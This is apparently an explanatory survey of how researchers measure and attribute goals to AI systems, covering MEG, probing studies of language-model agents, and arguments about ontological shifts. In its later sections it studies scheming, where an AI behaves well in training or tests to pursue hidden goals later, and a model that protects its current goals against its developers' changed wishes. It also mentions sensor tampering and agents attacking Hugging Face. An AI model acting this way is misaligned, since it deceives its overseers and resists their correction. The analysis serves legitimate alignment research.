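where *u* is the expected utility of an action and the sum runs over all the available actions. When β is 0, the choice is random. As β grows, the best action becomes almost certain.

Take the mouse that goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, and suppose that it values getting the cheese at +1 and missing it at −1. The model then predicts that it will go toward the cheese with probability

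exp(β) / [exp(β) + exp(−β)].

The best predictions come from the β that makes the model succeed exactly as often as the mouse. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives exp(2β) = 4, so β is ln 2, or about 0.69. To get the score, take the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the mouse's choices, and subtract what an observer would get by guessing:

MEG = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

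| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| 50% of the time | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high for goal-directedness as one that always gets it, since neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the avoider's score could be made negative. But its score for the opposite utility function would then be positive, so this doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

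MEG removes some of the observer's choices. They don't have to decide how competent the mouse is, because the calculation finds the best β. The units of utility don't matter either. If someone valued the cheese at +2 and its loss at −2, β would halve and the score would stay the same. Nothing can score above zero for an outcome it can't influence. However, scores grow with the number of decisions, so a mouse that got ten such choices right would score 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one.

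### Experiments on a cliff

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where a program must get from one top corner to the other. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and wind sometimes blows the program a square closer to it. The program earns 10 points on the goal square and loses 10 on a cliff square and 1 on any other square. In one experiment, the paper makes the task easier by extending the goal to a longer strip of squares. It then measures MEG for the best policy in each version, both against the true reward and against the best-fitting utility function that a neural network could find.

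| Length of the goal strip | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Many policies achieve an easy goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence of trying. The program also kept heading for the nearest part of the strip, so a utility function that rewarded only the squares in that part predicted its path better than the true reward did. In the top row, the fitted function does worse than the true reward, which can happen when the search gets stuck before finding the best function.

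In the other experiment, the program took a random action between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the version, and its best action otherwise. It generally scored lower the more random actions it took, as it should. But with only 10 per cent of actions random, it scored 2.4 for the reward it was pursuing and 26.1 for the fitted function. A likely reason is that MEG assumes mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward, while this program was as likely to act randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues' assumption that all mistakes are equally likely would have suited it better. An observer could include both models of error and see which fits the data better, much as one can allow for both fixed and changing goals.

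### Which outcomes to measure

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on which variables an observer measures it against. In particular, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, because a utility function like Shah's can reward only those actions. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very informative.

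Leaving the system's actions out of the utility function and counting only their results is a limited remedy, because the score still depends on which variables the function can include. Suppose the robot that always moves one room clockwise is equally likely to start in any of three rooms. Its MEG is 0 if utility can depend only on the room where it ends up, because it ends up in each room equally often, as a robot moving at random would. If utility can also depend on where it started, its MEG rises to ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible score for a choice among three options.

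The formula gives no grounds for forbidding utility functions that mention the starting point, because a starting point enters the arithmetic in the same way as a customer's request. Suppose an agent books flights to Lisbon, Oslo or Rome, whichever the customer asks for, and the three cities are equally popular. It scores 0 if the utility function can depend only on the destination, and 1.10 if it can also depend on the request. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction in such cases, and an agent that always books the right flight does seem to be aiming at something. Any rule that allows requests but forbids starting rooms has to come from the observer.

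Kenton and colleagues' test can help with this. If the airline's website swapped the buttons for Oslo and Rome, a good booking agent would notice and correct itself. If somebody reversed the robot's wheels and it kept sending the same signals to its motors, it would go anticlockwise, which would be good evidence that it never had the goal of going clockwise.

MEG is also poor at separating ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through certain intermediate states, it is at least as goal-directed toward those states as toward the outcome. A mouse that can get the cheese only by standing on a particular square scores at least as high for standing there as for getting the cheese. This result is useful to people worried about an AI system's distant aims, because evidence of those aims should appear early, but that evidence doesn't show what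 the aims are.

### When a state counts as a belief

People who call something an agent usually credit it with beliefs as well as goals. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, worked out when an observer can read a machine's physical states as beliefs. The observer assigns a belief to each state. The assignment is consistent if, whenever new data change the machine's state, updating the old state's belief on those data by Bayes' rule gives the new state's belief.

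For example, suppose a counter goes up by one when a coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails. One observer can describe the counter as working out whether the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time or 20 per cent. Each head multiplies the odds by 4, so a count of 2 represents odds of 16 to 1. Another observer can describe it as deciding between 60 and 40 per cent, in which case the same count represents odds of 2.25 to 1. Both interpretations are consistent at every step, and nothing in the counter favours either.

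McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, extended this approach to goals. They asked which combinations of a goal and an imagined environment would make a system's behaviour optimal. Every system has at least one such combination, although it may be trivial. If a system never acts at random, some combination makes its behaviour the only optimal one. The easiest to construct uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour permanently ruins its chances of achieving the goal.

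No behaviour is therefore unique to agents, and McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to tests like the one by Orseau and colleagues. The challenge is serious only if all these attributions are equally good. Orseau and colleagues can avoid it by giving less weight to goals that take longer to describe, but this requires choosing a language to describe them in. McGregor and colleagues agree that some attributions are more useful than others, but their framework doesn't yet rank them.

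They also found that an observer can't work out a system's beliefs while ignoring its goals. Suppose a shipwrecked sailor needs one distress call to get through, and she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that her first call got through. If it failed, the radio was on the wrong channel. She should change the channel and call again, because if help is already coming it doesn't matter what she does. She then acts exactly like someone who is certain that the first call failed, even though she thinks it probably succeeded.

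### Empty mazes and unreadable weights

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to objective measurement concern how MEG behaves in unusual mazes. If there is no cheese, a mouse looking for it can do no better than one wandering at random, so every policy scores 0. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, a mouse that wanted to reach it would also look no different from a random one.

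In both cases, we can't tell from the maze whether the mouse has the goal. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness is not proof of its absence, and an experimenter who wants to know whether a mouse likes cheese should test it with cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result for the black hole depends on which variables the model includes. For example, if the model included how soon the mouse falls in, a mouse that consistently took the quicker route would score above zero.

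Their objection that one can always describe a goal more finely is harder to answer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which behavioural experiments could in principle identify a goal. The experimenter must observe everything relevant and be able to change the environment at will, and the agent must act optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments. Agents built on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. MEG doesn't resolve the problem either, since in CliffWorld the narrower goal scored higher just because the program happened to satisfy it.

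Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's strategy, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. This practical obstacle doesn't make the answer relative to an observer. The best move in a chess position, for example, is the same for every observer, even though in most positions nobody can calculate it with certainty.

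Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be detected inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks that were easy enough for every network to master. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a meaningful test, neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can do the same job. They concede that the result may be due to the kind of classifier they used.

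That concession matters because a network's weights determine everything it does. One could run each network on examples of both tasks and see which it sorts better. If that works, the information was in the weights and the classifier failed to extract it. If a network sorts both tasks equally well, there may be nothing to find. Raw weights are also hard for a classifier to use, because shuffling the hidden units in any network with a hidden layer gives a different list of weights that does exactly the same thing. Ten hidden units have 3.6 million possible orders, and 1,000 examples cover very few of them.

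It isn't clear that these networks had goals, because sorting points into two groups is not much like steering events toward an outcome. The experiment is fair evidence that simple classifiers may fail on raw weights, but weak evidence about larger systems or about searches for goal-related representations like the one in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice in which brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task instead of any particular goal, and they take this as a sign that there may be no inner representation of the goal. But once the researchers in that study looked for the right thing, they did find something inside the mouse that guided it toward its goals.

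### Which choices remain

*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the worry about observers by pointing out that a measure like MEG makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. Two people who use the same variables, utility functions and data will get the same score, just as two people in the same reference frame will measure the same velocity for an object. But they still have to agree on those inputs, and some are easier to agree on than others.

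| Choice | Can researchers remove it? |
|---|---|
| Units of utility, and how competent the system is | Yes, by calculation |
| Which variables are decisions and which are goals | Yes, by experiment, but only under strong assumptions and for a given list of variables |
| Whether goals can change, and what mistakes look like | Mostly, by including several hypotheses and collecting more data |
| How to weigh simple goals against simple mechanisms | No |
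| Whether a system wants an outcome or wants to avoid it | Not from behaviour alone |
| How high a score makes something an agent | No, though clear cases pass or fail at any sensible level |
| Where the system's boundary lies | Not yet |
| Which variables to include | No, though experiments can expose omissions |

Researchers have made some progress on boundaries. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) defines an entity as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. For example, finding the front half of a mouse makes it very likely that the back half is there too, because half a mouse is much rarer than a whole one. Soap bubbles also qualify, so an entity needn't be an agent, and Biehl leaves the pursuit of goals undefined. The calculation is infeasible for large systems without major approximations, and it too starts from a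 list of variables someone has chosen.

That list is probably the most important choice left, but observers can check how much the score depends on it by adding items. The mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time still scores 0.19 if somebody also lists the colour of the walls, provided the colour doesn't affect the mouse's behaviour. The clockwise robot's score jumps from 0 to the maximum as soon as somebody lists its starting room. A jump is a good reason to swap the buttons and see what the agent does, but it doesn't prove that a goal is spurious, because the booking agent's score jumps in the same way when somebody lists the customer's request.

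## Whether an attributed goal predicts behaviour in new situations

Researchers who agree on variables, candidate goals and data can agree on how well a goal accounts for a system's past behaviour. That agreement doesn't settle whether the goal also predicts what the system will do in new situations, and the views of agency differ on this.

Suppose the mouse has gone to the cheese on a thousand runs, and the cheese is now at the top of a small ladder. If "it wants cheese" is only a short record of those runs, nothing follows about the ladder. If it describes something lasting about the mouse, we should expect the mouse to climb, or at least to look for a way up. Dennett is closer to this second reading than people often assume, because he counts a creature's dispositions as part of the pattern. The case is harder for people who think the choice of goal is arbitrary. One observer may say that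 the mouse wants cheese, and another that it wants to reach the end of whichever corridor smells of cheese. Both goals fit all thousand runs, but they give different predictions about the ladder, and at most one can be right.

### A gap in the argument for AI risk

People who warn that an AI system might drive humanity to extinction are predicting behaviour unlike anything on record. They usually explain this behaviour by saying that the system will be pursuing the wrong goal. Some AI safety researchers object that this explanation doesn't work if we accept Dennett's account, on which having a goal just means being reliably predictable in terms of it. All the evidence for the goal comes from situations that didn't end in extinction, so it is unclear why predictions based on it should stay reliable in the one situation that would. These researchers accept the intentional stance as an account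 of what people mean by agency, but they think the argument for AI risk also needs other kinds of evidence, such as how the system works inside or what training tends to produce.

Defenders of the stance reply that we can require an attributed goal to predict behaviour well when conditions change, as well as fit past behaviour, and can look for whatever in the system would make those predictions hold. On their view, facts about the system's mechanisms explain why the goal still predicts behaviour in new cases, while the stance still defines what we mean by calling the system an agent.

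Suppose a metal ball keeps rolling to a red square on a table, however often you push it away, because someone under the table is moving a magnet. "It wants to reach the red square" predicts the ball's movements until that person leaves, then fails. You could not foresee that failure by watching the ball for longer, but you could by looking under the table. The defenders seem right about what the word "agent" means, but the objectors seem right about what evidence a warning requires.

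### Two doctors who agree until conditions change

How much could an observer foresee if he knew the system's goal for certain? Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, answer this under assumptions that mostly favour the observer:

- The system acts as if it had a model of what causes what, and it always takes the action that this model rates best.
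- In the environment where the observer has watched it, the model is right about the effects of every available action.
- The observer knows what the system is trying to maximise, and has seen what each action leads to.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two fifths of its patients have healthy blood pressure, and B works for all of them while A works for half. Among the other three fifths, each treatment works for one patient in three. Overall, B works for 60 per cent of patients and A for 40 per cent, so an AI whose goal is patient recovery prescribes B.

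A hospital then wants to use the AI for people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The AI may not go on prescribing B. Perhaps B works well for people with healthy blood pressure because they are fitter, and not because of the blood pressure itself. The AI's past prescriptions don't reveal which explanation its decisions are based on. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree perfectly about all the patients so far.

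| What the AI believes | A succeeds with the new drug | B succeeds with the new drug | What it prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer can still work out some limits. B works for the two fifths who had healthy blood pressure anyway, and nobody knows about the rest, so its success rate with the new drug lies between 40 and 100 per cent. For the same reason, A's lies between 20 and 80 per cent. He could rule out A only if B's worst case beat A's best case, that is, if

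*P*(healthy pressure and recovery, with B) > *P*(healthy pressure and recovery, with A) + *P*(unhealthy pressure, with A).

Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so he can't rule out A. He could have if more than two thirds of the original patients had had healthy blood pressure and the treatments had worked for them at the same rates. Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of test is exact when the new condition fixes some variables at known values. This means that if the test doesn't rule out an action, some model that fits everything the observer has seen would make the AI choose it.

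Watching the AI in more environments narrows the range of actions it might take in a new one. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed without learning what, the observer can't rule out any action, however long he has watched.

Doubt about the AI's goal makes its next choice even harder to predict. Suppose the AI is maximising some measure of its own, which agrees at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient recovers. B might then look up to 64 percentage points worse than A to the AI, rather than up to 40. If the observer has no idea how the AI's measure relates to recovery, he can infer nothing about the AI's next choice from its past behaviour.

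The two medical AIs have the same goal and the same record, and differ only in their beliefs. An observer who says that each wants its patients to recover is right about both but still can't predict what either will do. This is a problem for forecasting an AI's conduct from its goal alone, but it doesn't make the goal or the beliefs observer-relative, because anyone who gave both systems a patient on the second drug would see them behave differently. Dennett could say that their beliefs differed all along, since they were disposed to act differently.

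The bounds may also be too pessimistic in practice. They allow for every model that fits the record, however contrived, whereas training probably makes some models much more likely than others. They also assume that the observer only watches. Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem showed how much an observer can learn about an agent that copes with many deliberate changes to its surroundings. But people can't safely give an AI a real chance to seize power to see what it does, whereas they can try out a new drug on a few patients.

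### A language model in a maze

An observer who can also examine a system's internals should predict its behaviour better. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* takes this approach with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025 and that is small by 2026 standards. The model was given a text map of an entire grid, including its walls, and asked to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as one would expect if it was trying to reach the goal and found those grids harder.

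They then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes shouldn't matter to an agent that wants to reach the goal, and none of them made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. That counts against summaries like "it tends to move right and down", which would have failed on the rotated grids.

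The model had more trouble with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it toward the key. The second figure is less striking than it looks, because only about 3 per cent of the model's moves were non-optimal, and a random wrong move would often go toward the key too. Stronger evidence comes from grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. In these grids, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent in the same grids without a key.

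The description "it wants to reach the goal square" predicted the model's behaviour well when the grid was rotated, but less well when a key was present. The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. We can add a liking for keys to the description, but we know about it only because someone tested a key. We don't know how a coin or a treasure chest would affect the model's behaviour.

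The researchers also used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes used the model's activity while it worked on a particular grid, and they did better than Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers, which had failed to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The probes identified about 70 per cent of the cells correctly, and their best estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average.

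This helps show why the model makes wrong moves, which its behaviour alone leaves open. It may not be aiming for the goal, or it may have misread the map. If it misread the map, we should expect it to do better with a clearer one. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the blurred map that the probes recovered, so misreading may explain many of the mistakes. But some wrong moves would be right on a slightly different map by chance, so the share explained by misreading is probably lower.

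Another probe was used to look for plans in the model's activity. Just before the model began to reason, the probe could predict its first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because a path through a grid often goes straight on for several squares, and a probe can learn this without finding any plan. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe predicted its next move correctly in 66 per cent of cases, up from 42 per cent beforehand, but became less accurate on longer sequences. Reasoning seems to turn a rough idea of the route into a decision about the next step.

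Nobody has shown that the model uses the information the probes found to choose its moves. The researchers replaced parts of its activity with activity from a grid in which the goal, or the model's own position, was elsewhere. This changed its moves only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had worked had no effect. The information might therefore be a by-product that doesn't influence the moves. Until researchers find the part of the model that determines its moves, they can't use that part to predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar maze.

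Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss a case where a test of this kind went better. Researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this isn't enough to show that the model uses the information, because a powerful probe might compute the board from a record of the moves. But if you edit the activity so that a black square becomes white, and the model changes its next move to suit, then it must be using that information. Othello-GPT passed this test. It also played equally well in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training.

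That is good evidence that something inside a network guides its behaviour in new situations, but it is closer to a belief than to a goal. Othello-GPT learned to predict moves, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it wants to win.

### Trying and being able

A mouse with poor eyesight may miss the cheese four times out of ten and still be trying as hard as a mouse that never misses. If you gave both of them glasses, you would want to know which one was trying. Performance alone doesn't separate effort from ability, so Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using the abilities it has:

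goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result).

The models worked with a handful of simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. Suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and a model can estimate heights well enough to average 17. If its towers average only 16, it scores 0.5. A model that is worse at estimating heights, and could average 16 at best, would score 1 for the same towers.

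To find out what each model could do, the researchers tested it on each part of the task separately. When asked only for the height of one block, models measured it many times. When measuring was a step toward building something, every model took significantly fewer measurements. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at assembling a given arrangement of blocks, but no better than the other models when they had to work out the arrangement first.

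Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across four different tasks. The ranking also mostly matched how readily the models rebuilt a fallen tower. This suggests that a model's behaviour on one task helps predict how hard it will try at another, as one would expect if goal-directedness were a lasting feature of a system. But every task involved blocks, and the models all date from early 2025 or before. Everitt and colleagues would like the measure to be tested on hundreds of tasks in dozens of areas before anyone relies on it.

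A low score could also mean that a model is pursuing a different goal. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early might be working hard towards that goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to measure only how hard a model pursues the goal it has been given. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

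An attributed goal also failed to predict behaviour in a new situation in Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, where models didn't write any better when good work would bring about an outcome they had said they preferred. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, which describes the experiments, reports that the models did change the quality of their work when told to play a role. For these models, the wording of the request seems to have predicted effort better than their stated preferences did.

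### Do schemers need real goals?

The disagreement matters most in practice for arguments about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training because it expects this to help it pursue some other goal later. Suppose training has made the flight-booking agent very good at completing bookings that please its customers. Its goal may be to help them, or it may be to complete bookings, with pleasing customers as the usual way to do that. Its goal may also be unrelated to travel, and it may behave well because it expects developers to release only well-behaved agents.

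According to one well-known argument, the third possibility is the most likely. Almost any goal could give an AI a reason to behave as its developers want during training, but only a few goals are the ones they intended. If training produces one of the goals that fit this behaviour, it will probably be a schemer's goal.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Of the rules that fit any set of training examples, far more give nonsense on other inputs than give sensible answers, yet trained networks usually give sensible answers. They think the argument wrongly assumes goal realism, in which a network has a slot for a goal, which training fills with one of the candidates, and a planner that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. As goal reductionists, they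 think that training shapes behaviour directly.

Critics reply that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's weights, and a simple, general rule may correspond to many more settings of the weights than a complicated one, so counting settings needn't lead to nonsensical predictions. This reply seems fair, but it also weakens the original argument, because nobody has counted how many settings produce schemers and how many produce helpful agents.

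Other people who worry about AI risk don't think their concern depends on goal realism. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that an AI wants something "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps turning back toward a target despite obstacles. If a blender tipped out oranges, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself in, we would say it had goals without knowing anything about its wiring. An AI that can finish long tasks in a messy world has to get around obstacles its developers didn't foresee, so this kind of wanting should increase with ability.

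Both sides have some evidence. The agent's behaviour with the key in the maze looks like a loose habit left over from training, as a reductionist would expect, and so do preferences that change with the wording of a question. But an agent that meets an error message, tries another website and then telephones the airline is hard to describe as a list of habits, for the reason Bennett gave about animals that find food in many different ways. You can predict from this persistence that an agent will find a way to its target, but not what the target is or how long the agent will keep it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were persistent in pursuing a goal they had got from another agent.

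The two views predict different behaviour. Suppose a customer tells the booking agent that her conference has been cancelled and she no longer needs to fly. If the agent's goal is to help her, it will stop trying to book the flight, but if its goal is to complete bookings, it will suggest a holiday or book the flight anyway. If the agent has only a collection of habits, its response will depend on which messages from its training hers most resembles, and a slight rewording of her message might change the response. Experimenters can try hundreds of such cases, and a single goal that predicts the agent's behaviour in all of them would be hard to dismiss as shorthand.

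A schemer is the exception, because it will act like a helpful agent for as long as it suspects a test. Bellot and colleagues' two doctors have identical records even though neither is hiding anything. A schemer also has a motive to keep its record identical to a helpful agent's, so we can't judge whether an AI is scheming from its good behaviour in tests it recognises.

### What would count as wanting something

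Philosophers have asked more generally whether language models want anything. Interpretationists such as Dennett and Davidson hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour and that behaviour is sufficiently complex. Representationalists such as Fodor also require internal states that stand for things and play the right part in causing the system's behaviour.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald make the interpretationist case with the example of a language model that uses an invented name, "Marion Starlight", for the French revolutionary Robespierre. We could in principle explain everything the model writes from its weights, but if we suppose that it intends "Marion Starlight" to mean Robespierre, we can also predict how it would answer questions nobody has asked it, such as how Marion Starlight died.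 Lederman and Mahowald take this as evidence that the model really has the intention. The prediction holds only within that conversation, because the name will mean nothing in the next one.

Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal by various means. They consider two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to write a poem and another wants to win at chess. Or perhaps the model has the same goal in every conversation, such as pleasing the user, and what it says often differs from what it believes.

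The two replies are weak at prediction for opposite reasons. If every conversation has its own agent, we can predict the chess player's later moves from its earlier ones, but nothing about tomorrow's conversation. A wish to please the user would cover every conversation, but almost any answer could count as an attempt to please. To be testable, this explanation would have to predict something that might not happen, such as the model agreeing with a user who is plainly wrong.

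They find the behaviour of recent AI agents striking. A coding agent breaks a large job into steps, writes a plan, runs tests and changes its approach when something fails. But its objective comes from the user, it usually forgets everything when the session ends, and its training, its developer's instructions and the user's request may conflict. They conclude that it is still an open question whether language models are stably disposed to act on beliefs and desires.

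They expect representationalists to have an easier time settling it, because researchers can inspect every number inside a language model, which they can't do with a brain. But *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that in standard cases the tools for looking inside a model can't, on their own, reliably classify an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention by the role it plays. If a state counts as a desire because of its role across many situations, researchers have to observe the model in many situations.

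### A model that thinks about its own training

Suppose a language model in training reasons about how its actions will shape later versions of itself, and acts to protect the goals it believes its developers wanted. If it has misunderstood what they wanted, the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

A system can have an opinion about its own goals without having definite goals. People are often wrong about their motives, and a model that has read millions of human descriptions of motives could produce one that has little to do with what drives it. The opinion can make the system's behaviour more predictable only if the system acts on it. Someone who thinks of herself as a vegetarian will act on that belief even in a country she has never visited, so her friends can predict that she won't order meat there. If a language model chooses its actions in training to fit a description of its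 goals, and training reinforces those actions, the description may gradually become true, and the model may become more predictable in new situations.

However, it matters which description that is. "Do what the developers want" and "keep the goals I have now" lead to the same actions as long as the model believes that the developers want it to have its present goals, but to opposite actions once the developers change their minds. A model that had never considered the difference might not yet be committed to either. An experimenter could find out which description fits by convincing the model that its developers now want something else and seeing whether it still protects the old goals.

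## Whether a far more capable AI would keep our concepts of agent and person

A system can keep its goal and still behave quite differently if the concepts in the goal change. "Protect people" contains the concept of a person, and an AI that keeps learning may replace the basic concepts it uses to model the world. This is called an ontological shift. "Agent" and "person" matter more here than most concepts because so many of the instructions people want an AI to follow contain one or the other.

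### A corridor with one place too many

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep some region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal no longer tells it which states of the world to prefer, and de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

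Physicists went through the same change and kept the concept of temperature, which they now define through energy and entropy. So a crisis can have a good solution, but an artificial agent needs a procedure for finding it. De Blanc proposes one and tries it on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

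The procedure looks for a translation from the new places to the old ones, and another in the opposite direction, so that each model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the effect of a step there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would from the new model directly. The two models should also agree about what it will see. The best translation from ten runs of a computer search was this:

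| Place in the new corridor | Place it counts as in the old one |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The goal of being at the right end survives because only the new right end translates into the old one. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the old place 2, the same translation would make the new place 2 worth 1 and the new place 3 worth about a half, although nobody had told the agent that any place was worth half. The right end was easy to carry over because the agent could see when it was there. No sensor reading picks out all persons and nothing else, so a goal about persons is more like a goal about place 2.

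de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. One could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors receive, since the range of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. He rejects this because people build agents to change the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with the signal.

Some concepts have barely changed as people revised their picture of the world. "Gold" still refers to the same metal now that chemists know about protons. Others have changed at the edges, as "fish" did when zoologists stopped counting whales. Chemists dropped "phlogiston", the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, because oxygen explained more. If a far more capable AI keeps our concept of "person" almost unchanged, an instruction to protect people will keep working. If it changes the concept at the edges,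 the instruction will fail in some unusual cases, and if it drops the concept, it may have nothing close to translate "person" into. A mind can also use a concept to make predictions without caring about the things it refers to, as a burglar can with "owner".

### Why a mind that predicts might keep them

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argues that AI systems trained to predict will probably end up with a concept of "human" close to ours. He begins with a simulation of every molecule in a forest. It contains all the information about the trees, but no part of it stands for "tree", so anyone who wanted to count them would have to work out which molecules belong together. By contrast, many neural networks have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees, even though their developers never labelled anything as a tree. This happens in networks with different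 designs and training data.

Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction. A network that predicts distant events from a summary doesn't have to pass enormous amounts of detail between parts of its calculation. He thinks "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way, because it summarises the information about one human that helps predict others far away. Human values are a harder case because they are a property of humans, not a kind of object. He compares them to the branching pattern of a tree, and thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent them in some simple form.

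He is much less confident that this would make an AI safe. Developers would still have to make the AI's goal refer to that representation and not to something that merely resembles it in the training data. He put the chance of the whole process succeeding without special effort at about 10 per cent, and perhaps half that in the long run.

### The Martian as a forecast

Wentworth concedes that a model that tracks every molecule doesn't need abstractions, but he doesn't expect any real system to be able to do this soon. Nozick imagined Martians who can do this and so predict our behavior by physics alone. If AI systems become more like these Martians as they improve, they will rely less and less on treating people as agents with goals, and may eventually stop doing so.

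A far more capable AI might predict people's behavior without our concepts of agent and person, and it wouldn't have to model their molecules to do so. Weather forecasters used to reason about fronts, the boundaries between masses of warm and cold air. Modern computer models calculate pressure, wind and temperature at millions of points without using fronts, though a forecaster can still draw them on the finished map. Similarly, an AI might predict what a shopper will buy from her sleep, her blood sugar and the last forty things on her screen, without representing what she wants. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and one byte for each would fit on a handful of large hard disks, but measuring that much detail in someone walking around a shop is much harder than storing it.

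Some AI safety researchers have described how this could go wrong. Suppose developers train an AI to do what a certain person would approve of, and it predicts her approval using concepts nobody else would recognise. While she is there, her reactions keep the AI's model of her accurate. If she dies, or the AI begins to plan for situations she will never see, it has only that model to rely on. The model matched her past behaviour, but it may not be much like a person.

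The best reply to this forecast is that a very capable AI will have to predict other AIs as well as people. Some of those AIs will be about as capable as it is, and it can't simulate them all in detail while also doing everything else, so it will need the shortcut for them. Dennett makes the same point about his Martians, who must treat one another as having beliefs and desires, and it applies more strongly as the number of capable machines grows. An AI that plans also has to predict how others would respond to thousands of different offers or threats, and a rough answer for each is often more useful than an exact answer for one.

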